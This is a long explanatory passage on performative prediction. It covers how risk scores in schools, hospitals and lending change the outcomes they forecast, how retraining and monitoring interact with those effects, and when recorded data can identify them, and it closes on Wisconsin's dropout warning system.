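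Suppose the first school tutors any group whose predicted graduation rate is below 75%. The original model predicts 60% for the weaker group, the school tutors them, and 80% graduate. Retrained on those results, the model predicts 80%, so the school stops the tutoring and 60% of the next year's pupils graduate. Retrained again, the model predicts 60% and the tutoring resumes, so the weaker group gets help only every other year.

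In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021), Liley, Emerson and colleagues analyse this kind of repeated refitting in general. They show that the successive scores may oscillate between two values in this way, or may converge to a point where they predict their own effect, as in the stable points described earlier. They argue that neither result is desirable. They also show that the scores can perform worse in use even as the methods for fitting them improve. In the school, a perfect refit takes the weaker pupils' tutors away, whereas a crude one might by luck have left their prediction below 75%, and they would have kept their tutors.

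Retraining can also make a harmful policy permanent. The intensive-care paper describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may have ECMO, a form of heart-lung support. Hospitals don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO these patients die, so the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO later improves enough that it could save them, nobody will notice. Similarly, once the clinic retrains its model on the new deaths, the model is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.70, but the clinic still withholds radiotherapy from the patients who need it most.

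In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated how fast a model could deteriorate in this way, using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. Roughly 10% of the patients had died. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the doctors believed it, the simulation assumed that the patient got palliative care and changed the record to a death. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records year by year.

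A model updated every year did much better than one left as it was in 1997 when this feedback was absent, but worse when it was present. In a separate test with a simpler type of model, the AUC barely changed over 50 updates because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but the false positive rate, the share of survivors wrongly predicted to die, kept rising. Retraining only on the most recent year's data was one of the worst strategies, although earlier work had recommended it because it adapts quickly when a hospital changes its record system.

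The simulation is deliberately extreme. When doctors trust the model completely, every false prediction of death causes a patient's death, and at the start the model wrongly predicts death for a fifth of the patients who would have survived. Real doctors would surely notice this. The deterioration is slower when the simulated doctors follow the model only some of the time.

In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) kept the worst-case assumption and looked for ways to limit the damage. A higher threshold for predicting death, which cut the initial false positive rate from 19% to 9%, gave better long-run performance than the threshold that scored best at the start. Simpler models also tended to perform better over time, because they were less able to fit the false deaths. The researchers point out that a silent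 trial, in which a hospital runs a model on current patients without showing doctors the results, can't detect this problem, because predictions that nobody sees don't change outcomes.

A study of a real system suggests a much weaker effect. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since 2020 to warn staff that a patient on a medical ward is deteriorating. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. The researchers then simulated retraining for several possible rates at which alerts save patients, and judged about 10% closest to what they had observed. Any one round of retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, although the changes added up over time. The hospital can therefore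 probably retrain once without much harm, but shouldn't retrain routinely without some correction.

### Removing or discounting the affected records

One correction is to leave out records the model may have altered. Adam and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in their first simulation, and the best was to drop every new patient the model had predicted would die. This did almost as well as removing exactly the false deaths, which nobody could identify in practice. Colacci and colleagues tried dropping patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and found that this may help.

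Their method can make a model overestimate risk. Suppose that out of 100 patients with alerts, 30 deteriorate, 10 stay well only because of the alert, and 60 were never in danger. The true risk without alerts is 40%. The method drops the 70 patients who stayed well, and a model trained on the remaining 30, all of whom deteriorated, could estimate the risk for patients with alerts at 100%.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, instead of removing them. With enough data, a hospital could also learn from patients whose doctors had no access to the prediction or continued treatment despite it. This would help most in the coma and ECMO cases, where otherwise no patient with a poor prognosis would live long enough to show it was wrong. But doctors don't decide at random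 which patients to keep treating. If they persist with the patients who seem strongest, a model trained on those patients will be too optimistic about the others.

### Holding back some of the scores

An institution can avoid that problem by picking some people at random, issuing no score for them, and retraining only on their outcomes, which the model has not influenced. Liley and colleagues discuss this remedy. Comparing this group's outcomes with everyone else's also shows whether the system helps.

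Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for how many people such a comparison needs. If the outcome happens to a share α₀ of one group and α₁ of the other, the minimum number in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

The figure 3.84 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For the school's weaker pupils, with graduation rates of 60% and 80%, N is about 40. For the lender's riskier borrowers, who default 36% of the time after a report of 30% and 38% of the time after a report of 40%, N is nearly 4,500. A study of this size has only about an even chance of detecting the effect, and doubling N raises that chance to around 80%. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that a given sample is too small to detect *regions of indistinguishability*, and a small lender's influence on its borrowers could easily be in one.

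The ethical objection to hold-out groups is that they can deny people useful help. If the school withholds its flags from 80 weaker pupils, about 16 who would have graduated with tutoring will not. That is hard to justify once the school knows that the tutoring works. But before anyone has tested the system, nobody knows which group is worse off. In the clinic, patients without a score would have kept receiving radiotherapy, and 50% of them would have survived instead of 30%. An institution could reasonably start with a large hold-out group and shrink it as evidence of benefit builds up.

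Hold-out groups also work less well if the scores influence how people without scores are treated. A doctor who has used a model for years may start applying what she has learned from it to all her patients. A counsellor with a fixed number of tutoring places will give other pupils any places that flagged pupils don't use. Randomising whole wards or schools reduces these problems but requires more people in the study.

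### Monitoring forecasts that people act on

Besides whether using a model helps patients, a hospital may also want to know whether the model's forecasts are still sound. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines this question using the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Doctors can respond to the prediction by scheduling an appointment five days after discharge.

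The simplest check is the model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who do return. Suppose that 40 in every 100 flagged patients would return without an appointment, that doctors give appointments to 80 of them, and that an appointment halves the risk. Then only 24 return. The hospital sees a predictive value of 24%, although the model was right that 40% would have returned without extra care. Feng and colleagues therefore define the target causally, as

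P(Y = 1 | flagged, do(A = a)),

which is the share of flagged patients who would return if all of them received the same care a. To estimate it, the hospital can give extra weight to patients who received unusual care. A flagged patient who had a one-in-five chance of going without an appointment, and did go without one, counts five times. This needs overlap, and unless the hospital assigned the appointments at random, it needs unconfoundedness as well. The better a model is, the more consistently doctors follow it, and the less overlap remains.

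The simulations compared several monitoring methods. Each used a CUSUM chart, which adds up the model's shortfalls over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The limit was set to give a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The model's accuracy deteriorated suddenly at the 500th patient. The naive method, which ignored the effect of the appointments, raised an alarm fastest when the deterioration affected everybody, but only because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped at deployment. In other cases it was among the slowest.

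The most sensitive of the methods that accounted for the appointments checked whether the model's risk estimates were too extreme for any subgroup of patients. This method doesn't need overlap to keep false alarms down, but its results are harder to interpret than a predictive value, and an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated for a small group from the start. Randomising appointments sped up detection when the forecasts went wrong for patients with an appointment, who were otherwise scarce, but slowed it down when they went wrong for patients without one.

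Another possibility is to monitor only the patients whom doctors left untreated. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can work if the hospital tracks calibration instead of the AUC. The method also requires that, at each level of predicted risk, the untreated patients either resemble the treated ones or differ from them by an amount that stays constant over time. If the difference is constant, the estimated risks are wrong by the same amount each year, so the hospital can still detect a change.

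This method can fail when doctors trust the model too much. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly every patient with a predicted risk above 50%, and the forecasts went wrong mainly for patients at high risk. So few of these patients were left to monitor that the alarm came much later than when doctors paid less attention to the score. The method worked on real records from a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it raised an alarm about a version of the model that the researchers left unchanged, while a version they kept retraining stayed calibrated.

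None of these methods would have helped the clinic's patients. Its forecast of 50% survival with radiotherapy was correct throughout, and a monitor that properly allowed for the change in treatment would have confirmed this. The mistake was to withhold treatment. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a system's overall effect on patients requires a different kind of randomisation.

### What regulators ask for

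Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed the main guidance on medical AI as it stood in early 2025. The FDA's guiding principles, which cover a product's whole life, call for monitoring after deployment and allow a manufacturer to describe planned updates in advance instead of seeking fresh approval for each one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in a paper on the use of AI in developing and monitoring medicines, also recommends planned monitoring. In both cases the monitoring is mostly or entirely of predictive performance, so the clinic's model would have passed. Liley and colleagues had already criticised an earlier FDA proposal to regulate products over their life cycle, arguing that routine updates can introduce bias. According to the intensive-care paper, TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for researchers publishing prediction models, does not require them to report how predictions and the treatments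 that follow might affect a model's later performance.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, mentions feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This fits the ECMO model well if it keeps retraining itself, but not the clinic's original model, which harmed patients without learning anything new. The Act's broader duties on risk management might cover that case.

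The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. All the methods above need these logs, because an analyst can't correct for the effect of a prediction without a record of it. But organisations that use a system generally have to keep its logs for only six months, whereas a borrower may take years to default and a pupil flagged at thirteen takes five years to graduate. The general logging rule also does not require logs to include what the doctor or loan officer did in response, and without that information an analyst can't tell a false alarm from a warning that helped prevent the outcome.

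As passed, the EU AI Act was to apply to most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates are no longer reliable.

### The case for testing accuracy before deployment

Before anyone acts on a model's predictions, its accuracy measures how well it predicts what happens under existing care. A hospital needs to know this to plan its beds. Testing the model on new patients can also reveal faulty data or show that the model works at one hospital but not another. A silent trial is a good way to measure this accuracy because the predictions can't affect the results.

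Accuracy before deployment also affects how much good a system can do, provided that the people at highest risk gain the most from help. The first school's tutoring halves the weaker group's risk of dropping out, from 40% to 20%. Suppose it would also halve the stronger group's risk, from 10% to 5%. If the school has 100 pupils in each group and 100 tutoring places, giving every place to the weaker group prevents 20 dropouts. A lottery would prevent 12 or 13, so a model that can tell the groups apart lets the school prevent 7 or 8 more.

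In the clinic, the same ability does harm. If the clinic had chosen at random which 100 of its 200 patients to stop treating, about half of them would have had fast-growing tumours, and there would have been ten extra deaths. Because its model identified those tumours perfectly, there were 20. A more accurate model increases the benefit of a good response to risk and the harm of a bad one, so a validation study is useful only alongside evidence about who benefits from the treatment.

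## Whether recorded data can reveal the effect of predictions

Most institutions have never withheld a score or assigned one at random, but they have years of records showing what they knew about each person, what happened to that person, and sometimes what the model predicted. If a lender could work out from these records how its borrowers would have fared under other predictions, it could judge a new model before using it.

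In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gave the first systematic account of when this is possible. The quantity they want is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if somebody sets their prediction to ŷ. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, this is the response function. An analyst who knows it can put in a new model's predictions and read off the outcomes to expect.

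M is *identifiable* if, with unlimited records, only one function would fit both the records and the analyst's assumptions. So if M is not identifiable, collecting more records of the same kind will not help.

### The cost of ignoring past predictions

Analysts usually train a model on features and outcomes and leave out the predictions that people received from the model in use at the time. The outcomes include an effect of those predictions that the analyst cannot see. This does little harm while the old model stays in use, but it causes errors when a new one replaces it.

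Suppose that the outcome is some function of the features plus α times the prediction, so that α is the strength of the performative effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that switching models adds an error between

(c₁/2) × α² × d² and (c₂/2) × α² × d²,

where d² is the average squared difference between the old and new predictions, and c₁ and c₂ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. For squared error both are 2, so the extra error is exactly α²d².

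In the invented lender example, when the lender reports a 40% risk of default for the riskier borrowers, 38% of them default, and a model trained on those records will correctly estimate 38%. If the lender then lowers its report to 10%, only 32% default, because the default rate falls by 0.20 percentage points for each point the report falls. The estimate is now 6 points too high, which adds 0.06² = 0.20² × 0.30² = 0.0036 to the squared error. Halving the change in the report would cut this extra error to a quarter. A lender can therefore often ignore the problem if it adjusts its model slightly each year, but not if it buys a new scoring system.

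The extra error is zero only if predictions have no effect on outcomes or the new model makes the same predictions as the old one. A model that stays the same can therefore appear accurate for years, even if its predictions affect outcomes.

### Three explanations for the same records

One possible remedy is to save the old predictions and train a second model to forecast the outcome from both the features and the prediction. The analyst then changes the prediction fed to this model to estimate what would happen under different predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this *predicting from predictions*, and it can fail even when the records are perfect.

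Suppose a model uses a single feature x, outcomes follow y = x + 0.5ŷ, and the deployed model is ŷ = x. Everyone with x = 2 receives a prediction of 2 and has an outcome of 3. Across the population, the analyst sees only that y = 1.5x, a pattern that fits at least three explanations.

| Explanation | Effect of raising the prediction by 1 | Outcome at x = 2 under the old model | Outcome at x = 2 if a new model predicts 0 |
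|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1.5x | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| y = x + 0.5ŷ | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| y = 1.5ŷ | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

Any formula y = ax + bŷ with a + b = 1.5 fits the data equally well, including formulas in which the prediction has a negative effect (b < 0). Data on a million more people would not narrow the choice, because their predictions would also equal x.

The lender with two groups of borrowers has the same difficulty. It reports a default risk of 10% for the safer group, of whom 12% default, and 40% for the riskier group, of whom 38% default. The true effect of the scores is 0.20, but the records would look the same if the scores had no effect and the groups' underlying default rates differed by 26 points, or if the groups were identical and the effect were 0.87.

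Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that records from a *deterministic* model, one that always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, cannot reveal the effect of its predictions unless the analyst can assume something more. The proof takes the true M and constructs an alternative that ignores the prediction input and instead computes the old model's prediction from x. The alternative fits every record but gives wrong results as soon as the model changes. The data lack overlap, since people with the same features never receive different predictions. Liu and colleagues raise the same objection to treating risk scores as treatments in observational studies.

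Three features of real systems can supply the missing information: some randomness in the predictions, a deployed model that is more complicated than the world it describes, and a model that issues only a few distinct predictions.

### Randomness in the predictions

If a model adds noise to its predictions, people with the same features receive different ones. Suppose that, by chance, three people with x = 2 receive predictions of 1, 2 and 3, and their outcomes are 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Each extra unit of prediction adds 0.5 to the outcome, so only the middle row of the table fits these data.

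This route needs the fewest assumptions. The effect can differ from person to person and need not be linear. It mainly requires *output overlap*, meaning the old model had some chance of giving each person the prediction that the new one will give. If noise moves a borrower's score by at most 2 percentage points, the data can show the effect of a change that small, but not the effect of a fall from 40% to 10%.

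Systems that use *differential privacy* already add noise to the results they release, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into them. This noise can typically take any value, which in principle gives output overlap with every possible new model. But very large noise values are so rare that an analyst would need a huge number of records to learn from them.

The randomness can also come from a later decision, if the score affects the borrower only through that decision, or from noise in the features. For example, a college might predict a student's results from an SAT score, which is an imperfect measure of ability. Two equally able students can receive different predictions because one of them slept badly before the test. To use this noise, the analyst has to know how much luck usually affects test scores.

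Without such accidents, an institution would have to randomise on purpose. A lender, for example, would have to set interest rates partly at random. In 2022, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues believed that regulation prevented this.

### A model more complex than the direct link

The effect can be identifiable even if the model is deterministic. Suppose that the deployed model is ŷ = x² + x, and that outcomes still follow y = x + 0.5ŷ. Substituting gives

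y = x + 0.5(x² + x) = 1.5x + 0.5x².

Suppose the prediction is ŷ = x + x² and the recorded outcomes follow y = 1.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who is sure that the direct link from feature to outcome is a straight line will fit y = ax + bŷ, which equals (a + b)x + bx². Matching the x² terms gives b = 0.5, and matching the x terms gives a + b = 1.5, so a = 1. These are the only values that fit, and they are the correct ones. The analyst can find them because, by assumption, the feature alone can only produce a straight line, so any curve in the outcomes must have come through the prediction.

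The general theorem assumes that the direct link belongs to a known family of functions, such as straight lines, and that the deployed model is not a multiple of any function in that family. It also assumes that the effect is *separable*, meaning that the outcome is the sum of a part that depends on the features and a part that depends on the prediction. The same change in prediction therefore moves everybody's outcome by the same amount.

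If the direct link might be curved, the solution is no longer unique, because y = 1.5x + 0.5x² with no performative effect fits just as well. Both explanations give the same outcome for every person in the records, so we cannot tell from the records which is right.

A failure of separability is just as hard to notice. Suppose the effect of each unit of prediction is 0.5x/(x + 1), which is 0.25 for people with x = 1 and 0.33 for people with x = 2. Outcomes then follow x + 0.5x². An analyst who assumes separability will find that 0.5x + 0.5ŷ fits perfectly and report an effect of 0.5 for everybody.

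Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider this route realistic because modern models often have far more parameters than the relation they describe. This is only partly reassuring, because institutions fit their models to outcomes, so a good model reproduces any curves in the direct link. In the extreme case, the predictions all come true after deployment, so that ŷ = g(x) + αŷ, where g is the direct link. Then ŷ is g(x)/(1 − α), an exact multiple of the direct link, and the effect is not identifiable. An analyst who takes this route is learning from the model's mistakes, in the form of complexity that is absent from the world, and a better model makes fewer mistakes.

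### Predictions with only a few values

Many systems sort people into a few classes, such as flagged and not flagged. Suppose the model predicts 0 for everyone with x below 1 and 1 for everyone else, and outcomes again follow y = x + 0.5ŷ. People just below the cutoff have outcomes close to 1, and people just above it have outcomes close to 1.5. Their features are nearly identical, so the jump of 0.5 must come from the prediction. On either side of the cutoff, the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of x, which is the direct link between x and the outcome.

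This is a regression discontinuity design. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Wisconsin's dropout scores as one example. The design requires the features to vary continuously and to affect the outcome smoothly. It fails if something else changes at the same cutoff, for instance if eligibility for a state grant depends on the same test score threshold.

The size of the jump applies to people near the cutoff. It applies to everybody else only if separability holds, in which case the analyst can evaluate any new set of classes. Suppose instead that a high interest rate adds 5 percentage points to the default risk of borrowers at the cutoff but 15 points to that of much poorer borrowers. The jump in the records will be 5 points, and a lender who used that figure to estimate the benefit of offering the poorer borrowers the low rate would underestimate it by two thirds.

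Here the analyst can partly check separability. When a model uses several features, very different people can end up near the same cutoff, one borrower because of a low income and another because of a missed payment. Separability implies that the jump is the same size for both. Unequal jumps refute it, but equal jumps do not prove that the effect is the same far from the cutoff.

If professionals sometimes overrule the classification, crossing the cutoff only makes the action more likely, so the analyst needs a "fuzzy" version of the design. Updates to the model or cutoff are harder to handle. When a hospital bases them on earlier patients' results, the treatment of those patients affects who receives treatment later. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes working out what score each patient would have had under the models and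 cutoffs used for earlier patients. The analyst estimates outcomes from the full set of scores, then averages over all of them except the one the patient actually received. If the hospital never updates its model or cutoff, this method reduces to an ordinary regression discontinuity.

### Tests on census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three routes on census records of 195,665 people in California. The features, such as age, occupation and education, were real, but the researchers generated the predictions and outcomes themselves so that they knew the true effect and could vary its strength. They trained the old model on people's real incomes and the new one on randomly shuffled incomes, so the two models made very different predictions. They then forecast outcomes under the new model, once from the features alone and once from the features plus the prediction.

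When the old model was an ordinary linear model, adding its prediction made the forecasts worse. The old predictions summarised the direct link so well that the second model put all its weight on them and none on the features, as in the bottom row of the table above. In that example, when a new model predicts 0 for someone with x = 2, the true outcome is 2. The feature alone gives a forecast of 3 and the bottom row gives 0, so adding the prediction increases the error from 1 to 2. In the census test, the error with the prediction included was high even when the performative effect was weak. The error from features alone grew with the strength of the effect but was always lower.

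The researchers then changed the old model in three ways, one for each route: they added random noise to its predictions, gave it squares and products of the features as inputs, or rounded its predictions to four values. Each change alone reversed the result, making forecasts that used the prediction as accurate as those of a model trained directly on outcomes under the new system.

A little noise was enough, at least with about 200,000 records. With 5,000, the errors grew larger and more variable the further the new model's predictions were from the old ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise institutions to change their models in small steps and learn from each, instead of relying on the records to predict the effect of a drastic change.

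In tests using data on incomes, travel times and credit, they also gave the second model the wrong form for the direct link. Including the prediction still helped at almost every strength of the effect. It hurt slightly when the effect was very weak, because the second model treated a correlation between predictions and outcomes as influence.

The researchers built the effect to be separable in all of these tests. The results are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence that the effects of real credit scores or dropout warnings are separable.

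### When one person's prediction affects another

The target M(x, ŷ) also assumes that a person's outcome doesn't depend on anyone else's prediction. The navigation service is an exception, because travel time on a side road depends on how many other drivers the service has sent there.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyse a simple kind of spillover, in which

Yᵢ = g(Xᵢ) + αŶᵢ + βGᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the average prediction for person i's neighbours. Suppose that the neighbours are classmates, that a pupil who hears a better prediction works harder, and that α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. If a school raises one pupil's prediction by 10 points, his expected mark rises by 3. If it raises the whole class's predictions by 10 points, his mark rises by 4.

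Classmates often resemble one another, so a model tends to give them similar predictions. If the predictions are identical within each class, an analyst cannot separate α from β using the records, and will estimate 0.4 if the effect is otherwise identifiable. That is too high for a change to one pupil's prediction, but it is correct for a new model that the school applies to everybody, provided the new model also gives classmates identical predictions. An experiment that changed one pupil's prediction at a time would give an estimate of 0.3, which understates the new model's effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues see this as an advantage of ordinary records over such experiments. The advantage disappears if the new model gives different predictions to classmates who received the same prediction from the old one.

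Spillovers can also cancel a benefit. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but was ineffective in a larger trial. The non-profit that ran it had few staff, so patients waited longer for help when it served more of them at once. Estimates from a small rollout of a warning system could mislead a school in the same way if its tutors were already busy.

### Unrecorded reasons and changing features

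Hidden confounders are less of a problem for estimating the effect of a score than for estimating the effects of most treatments, because a model computes the score only from its inputs. If the analyst has every input, no unrecorded fact about a borrower can have influenced her score. Hidden confounders can still bias the estimate when the records omit an input, when staff alter scores by hand, or when the analyst studies the decisions people made after seeing the scores.

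Suppose 200 borrowers have the same features and the same score, but half of them strike the loan officer as disorganised. At the low interest rate, 45% of the disorganised borrowers and 25% of the others would default, and the high rate adds 5 points in both groups. The officer charges the high rate to 80 of the disorganised borrowers and 20 of the others. Then 46% of the borrowers on the high rate default, compared with 29% of those on the low rate. An analyst who doesn't know the officer's impressions will estimate that the high rate adds 17 points instead of 5.

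Liu and colleagues think that human discretion probably introduces confounders of this kind wherever professionals make the final decision, and they stress that these confounders cannot be detected from the data. One response is *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors influence decisions and reports the range of effects possible within that limit.

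Ordinary corrections, such as giving extra weight to people who received an unlikely treatment, can produce large errors when a hidden factor affects who receives treatment. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) reports experiments in which the calibration error of risk scores built with such weights rose from 0.061 to 0.253 as the hidden factor's influence on treatment grew. Scores built with full information had an error of 0.050.

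A different problem arises when predictions change the features X, which the theory assumes they do not. The assumption is reasonable for a single prediction if the analyst uses the features as they were when the model made it. Features measured later may already reflect the prediction. If a high interest rate reduces a borrower's savings, and the lack of savings then leads to default, an analyst who adjusts for the later savings will remove part of the effect she is trying to measure. Over several years, the population may also shift towards kinds of people who do not appear in the old model's records. Gaming makes this worse, because a borrower who has learned to look safe is not comparable with one who always looked safe.

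### Ranges instead of a single answer

An analyst who cannot defend the assumptions behind any of the three routes may still be able to rule out some effects, an approach called *partial identification*.

Small changes to a model are much easier to evaluate from records than large ones. In the example where the deployed model is ŷ = x, the records show that a + b = 1.5, where a is the direct link and b is the effect of the prediction. If earlier research puts a between 0.8 and 1.2, then b lies between 0.3 and 0.7. For people with x = 2, the outcome will be between 1.6 and 2.4 if a new model predicts 0, but between 2.86 and 2.94 if it predicts 1.8 instead of the old 2.

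Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, applied this idea to the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. One score adds points for factors such as a pending charge or earlier violent convictions, and anyone with four or more points gets a flag for a higher risk of violent crime. The rule has no exceptions, so an analyst cannot learn what the flag does by comparing flagged and unflagged defendants who both have five points.

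Ben-Michael and colleagues work out every pattern of outcomes consistent with the records and with limits on how outcomes can vary. They then choose the scoring rule that does best in the worst case, which limits the probability of doing worse than the existing rule. When they gave a new violent crime a fairly low weight, they found that the county could safely classify more defendants as low-risk. When they gave it a high weight, the method kept the existing rule. It also kept the existing recommendations on cash bail, because the data from 1,891 cases were too noisy to support a change.

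This caution is sensible if the current rule is tolerable. It is less attractive for the hypothetical lender that has always charged its borrowers the high rate, because the lender would keep charging that rate if the evidence were weak.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the system

A hospital may be less interested in the effect of one score compared with another than in whether its patients do better with the system than without it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, treat these as two *domains*, in which people with the same features can have different outcomes. Moving from one to the other is a *causal domain shift*. The *deployment effect* is

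E[Y | do(system on)] − E[Y | do(system off)],

and the *retraining effect* compares a retrained model with the current one in the same way. They prove that features and outcomes from one domain alone do not determine what would happen in the other.

Their solution is to measure whatever carries the system's influence, usually a professional's action. The action and the features together form a *domain pivot* if, given both, the outcome doesn't depend on whether the system was on. The analyst then needs to observe the action in both domains but the outcome in only one.

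Suppose a school has no warning system. Among pupils with certain features, counsellors tutor 20%. The graduation rate is 80% with tutoring and 60% without, or 64% overall. The school now shows some counsellors the flags that a new system would produce and asks whom they would tutor, while counsellors who have not seen the flags make the real decisions. If the first group would tutor 90% of these pupils, the expected graduation rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%. The school can thus estimate a deployment effect of 14 percentage points before treating any pupil differently.

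Once the system is running, the school can reverse the procedure by asking counsellors for their plans before revealing the flag, then using the answers to estimate what would have happened without the flag. This gives a *baseline predictor*, which estimates the risk a pupil would face if the system were off. A warning should report that risk. When there are many features, Boeken and colleagues use *repeated regression*. The analyst regresses outcomes on features and actions, uses the fitted model to estimate each person's expected outcome under their planned action, and then regresses those expected outcomes on the features alone.

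In a demonstration of the method on simulated data, about half the population suffers a bad outcome without the system. The system prompts action that reduces this share to about 3%, for an estimated deployment effect of −0.47. A model retrained on the improved outcomes would predict little risk and prompt little action. The method estimates the retraining effect at +0.47 before anyone has used the new model, and repeated regression recovers the original risks.

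The method depends on the pivot condition, which fails if a flag also discourages the pupil, or if counsellors choose whom to tutor for unrecorded reasons that affect graduation. Counsellors may also act differently from how they said they would. Nobody can test the condition before deployment, because there are no outcomes from the other domain yet. But Boeken and colleagues prove that when those outcomes are missing, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so an institution that relies on planned actions needs it unless it makes other assumptions.

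The approach also applies to selective labels, as long as the pivot accounts for why outcomes are missing. A lender could estimate how often refused applicants would have defaulted, but only if it had lent to some similar applicants.

### Error bars when the data depend on the model

Even when a quantity is identifiable, its estimate has sampling error, and performativity changes the size of that error. If the lender's first estimate is slightly too high by chance, its next report will be too high, a few more borrowers will default, and part of that error will carry over into the next estimate. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals that account for this carryover. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended the method in a paper with the same main title.

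In their formula, the variance after each round of retraining is the usual sampling variance plus a share of the previous round's variance. For a single number, that share is the square of how much one report moves the next. With the lender's effect of 0.20, the share is 4%, so confidence intervals should be about 2% wider than usual once retraining settles. With an effect of 0.60, they should be 25% wider.

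Gao and colleagues tested the intervals on a simulated lending market in which high interest rates drive away the safer borrowers. When this response was strong, an ordinary 95% interval calculated from a single round of 10,000 borrowers contained the stable model only 4.43% of the time, because one round of training was far too little to reach it. After 20 rounds, intervals that ignored error inherited from earlier rounds contained the correct value for that round 88.77% of the time, compared with 94.67% for intervals corrected for it. When the response was weak, the correction made almost no difference, but the single-round interval still contained the stable model only 82% of the time.

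These intervals describe a model's parameters and the stable point, not how much a prediction changes a person's outcome. They also require the analyst either to know how the population responds or to collect data from deployments with slightly altered parameters, which provide variation that ordinary records lack. If the analyst wrongly assumes, for example, that the direct link is linear, more records will only narrow the interval around the wrong effect.

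### What an institution has to record

All of these methods need information that many institutions discard. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observed that public datasets for testing models rarely include the predictions people received. One credit dataset they used lists ten features for each borrower, including age, income and late payments, and records whether the borrower fell seriously behind on a loan. It contains no score from any lender, so nobody can use it to find out whether scores contributed to the missed payments.

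An institution that wants to learn the effect of its predictions should keep the following.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The prediction as people saw it, after any noise, rounding or manual change | People reacted to this figure, not to the model's raw output |
| Every input, as it stood when the model ran | Later values may already reflect the prediction |
| The model version and the cutoffs in force at the time | The analyst can compute what other versions would have predicted for the same person |
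| The chance of each possible prediction, if chance played a part | People who received an unlikely prediction need more weight |
| Who saw the prediction, what they did, and why they overruled it | The action may serve as a pivot, and the reason may be a confounder |
| The outcome, or why it is missing | A refused loan is different from a repaid one |
| Which class, ward or office the person belonged to | The analyst can look for spillovers |

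Most of this takes little effort to record, since the system produces it anyway. If the model is deterministic, an institution that has lost its old scores can recompute them from the saved model and inputs, but it cannot recover random noise that it failed to log. Staff need time to record reasons and planned actions, so it may make sense to collect these for only a sample of cases. The institution also has to keep the records until the outcomes are known, which is often long after the six months that the EU's AI Act generally requires.

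## What the cutoffs in Wisconsin's dropout scores show

For its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), Wisconsin's education department recorded each student's inputs, score, the label that schools saw and, years later, whether the student had graduated. Because the label changed at fixed cutoffs, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) could use a regression discontinuity to estimate the label's effect on graduation. The study draws on about 215,000 students and is the first large evaluation of how such a system affects graduation rates.

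### How the system worked

About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate from high school on time, one of the highest rates in the United States, but the gaps between groups are among the widest. In 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for white students and 75% for Black students. In 2011 the state education department asked for $20 million for struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker instead cut state funding for public schools by nearly $800 million, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, a summary of the technology news site's 2023 reporting. The department then turned to prediction and began piloting DEWS in 2012.

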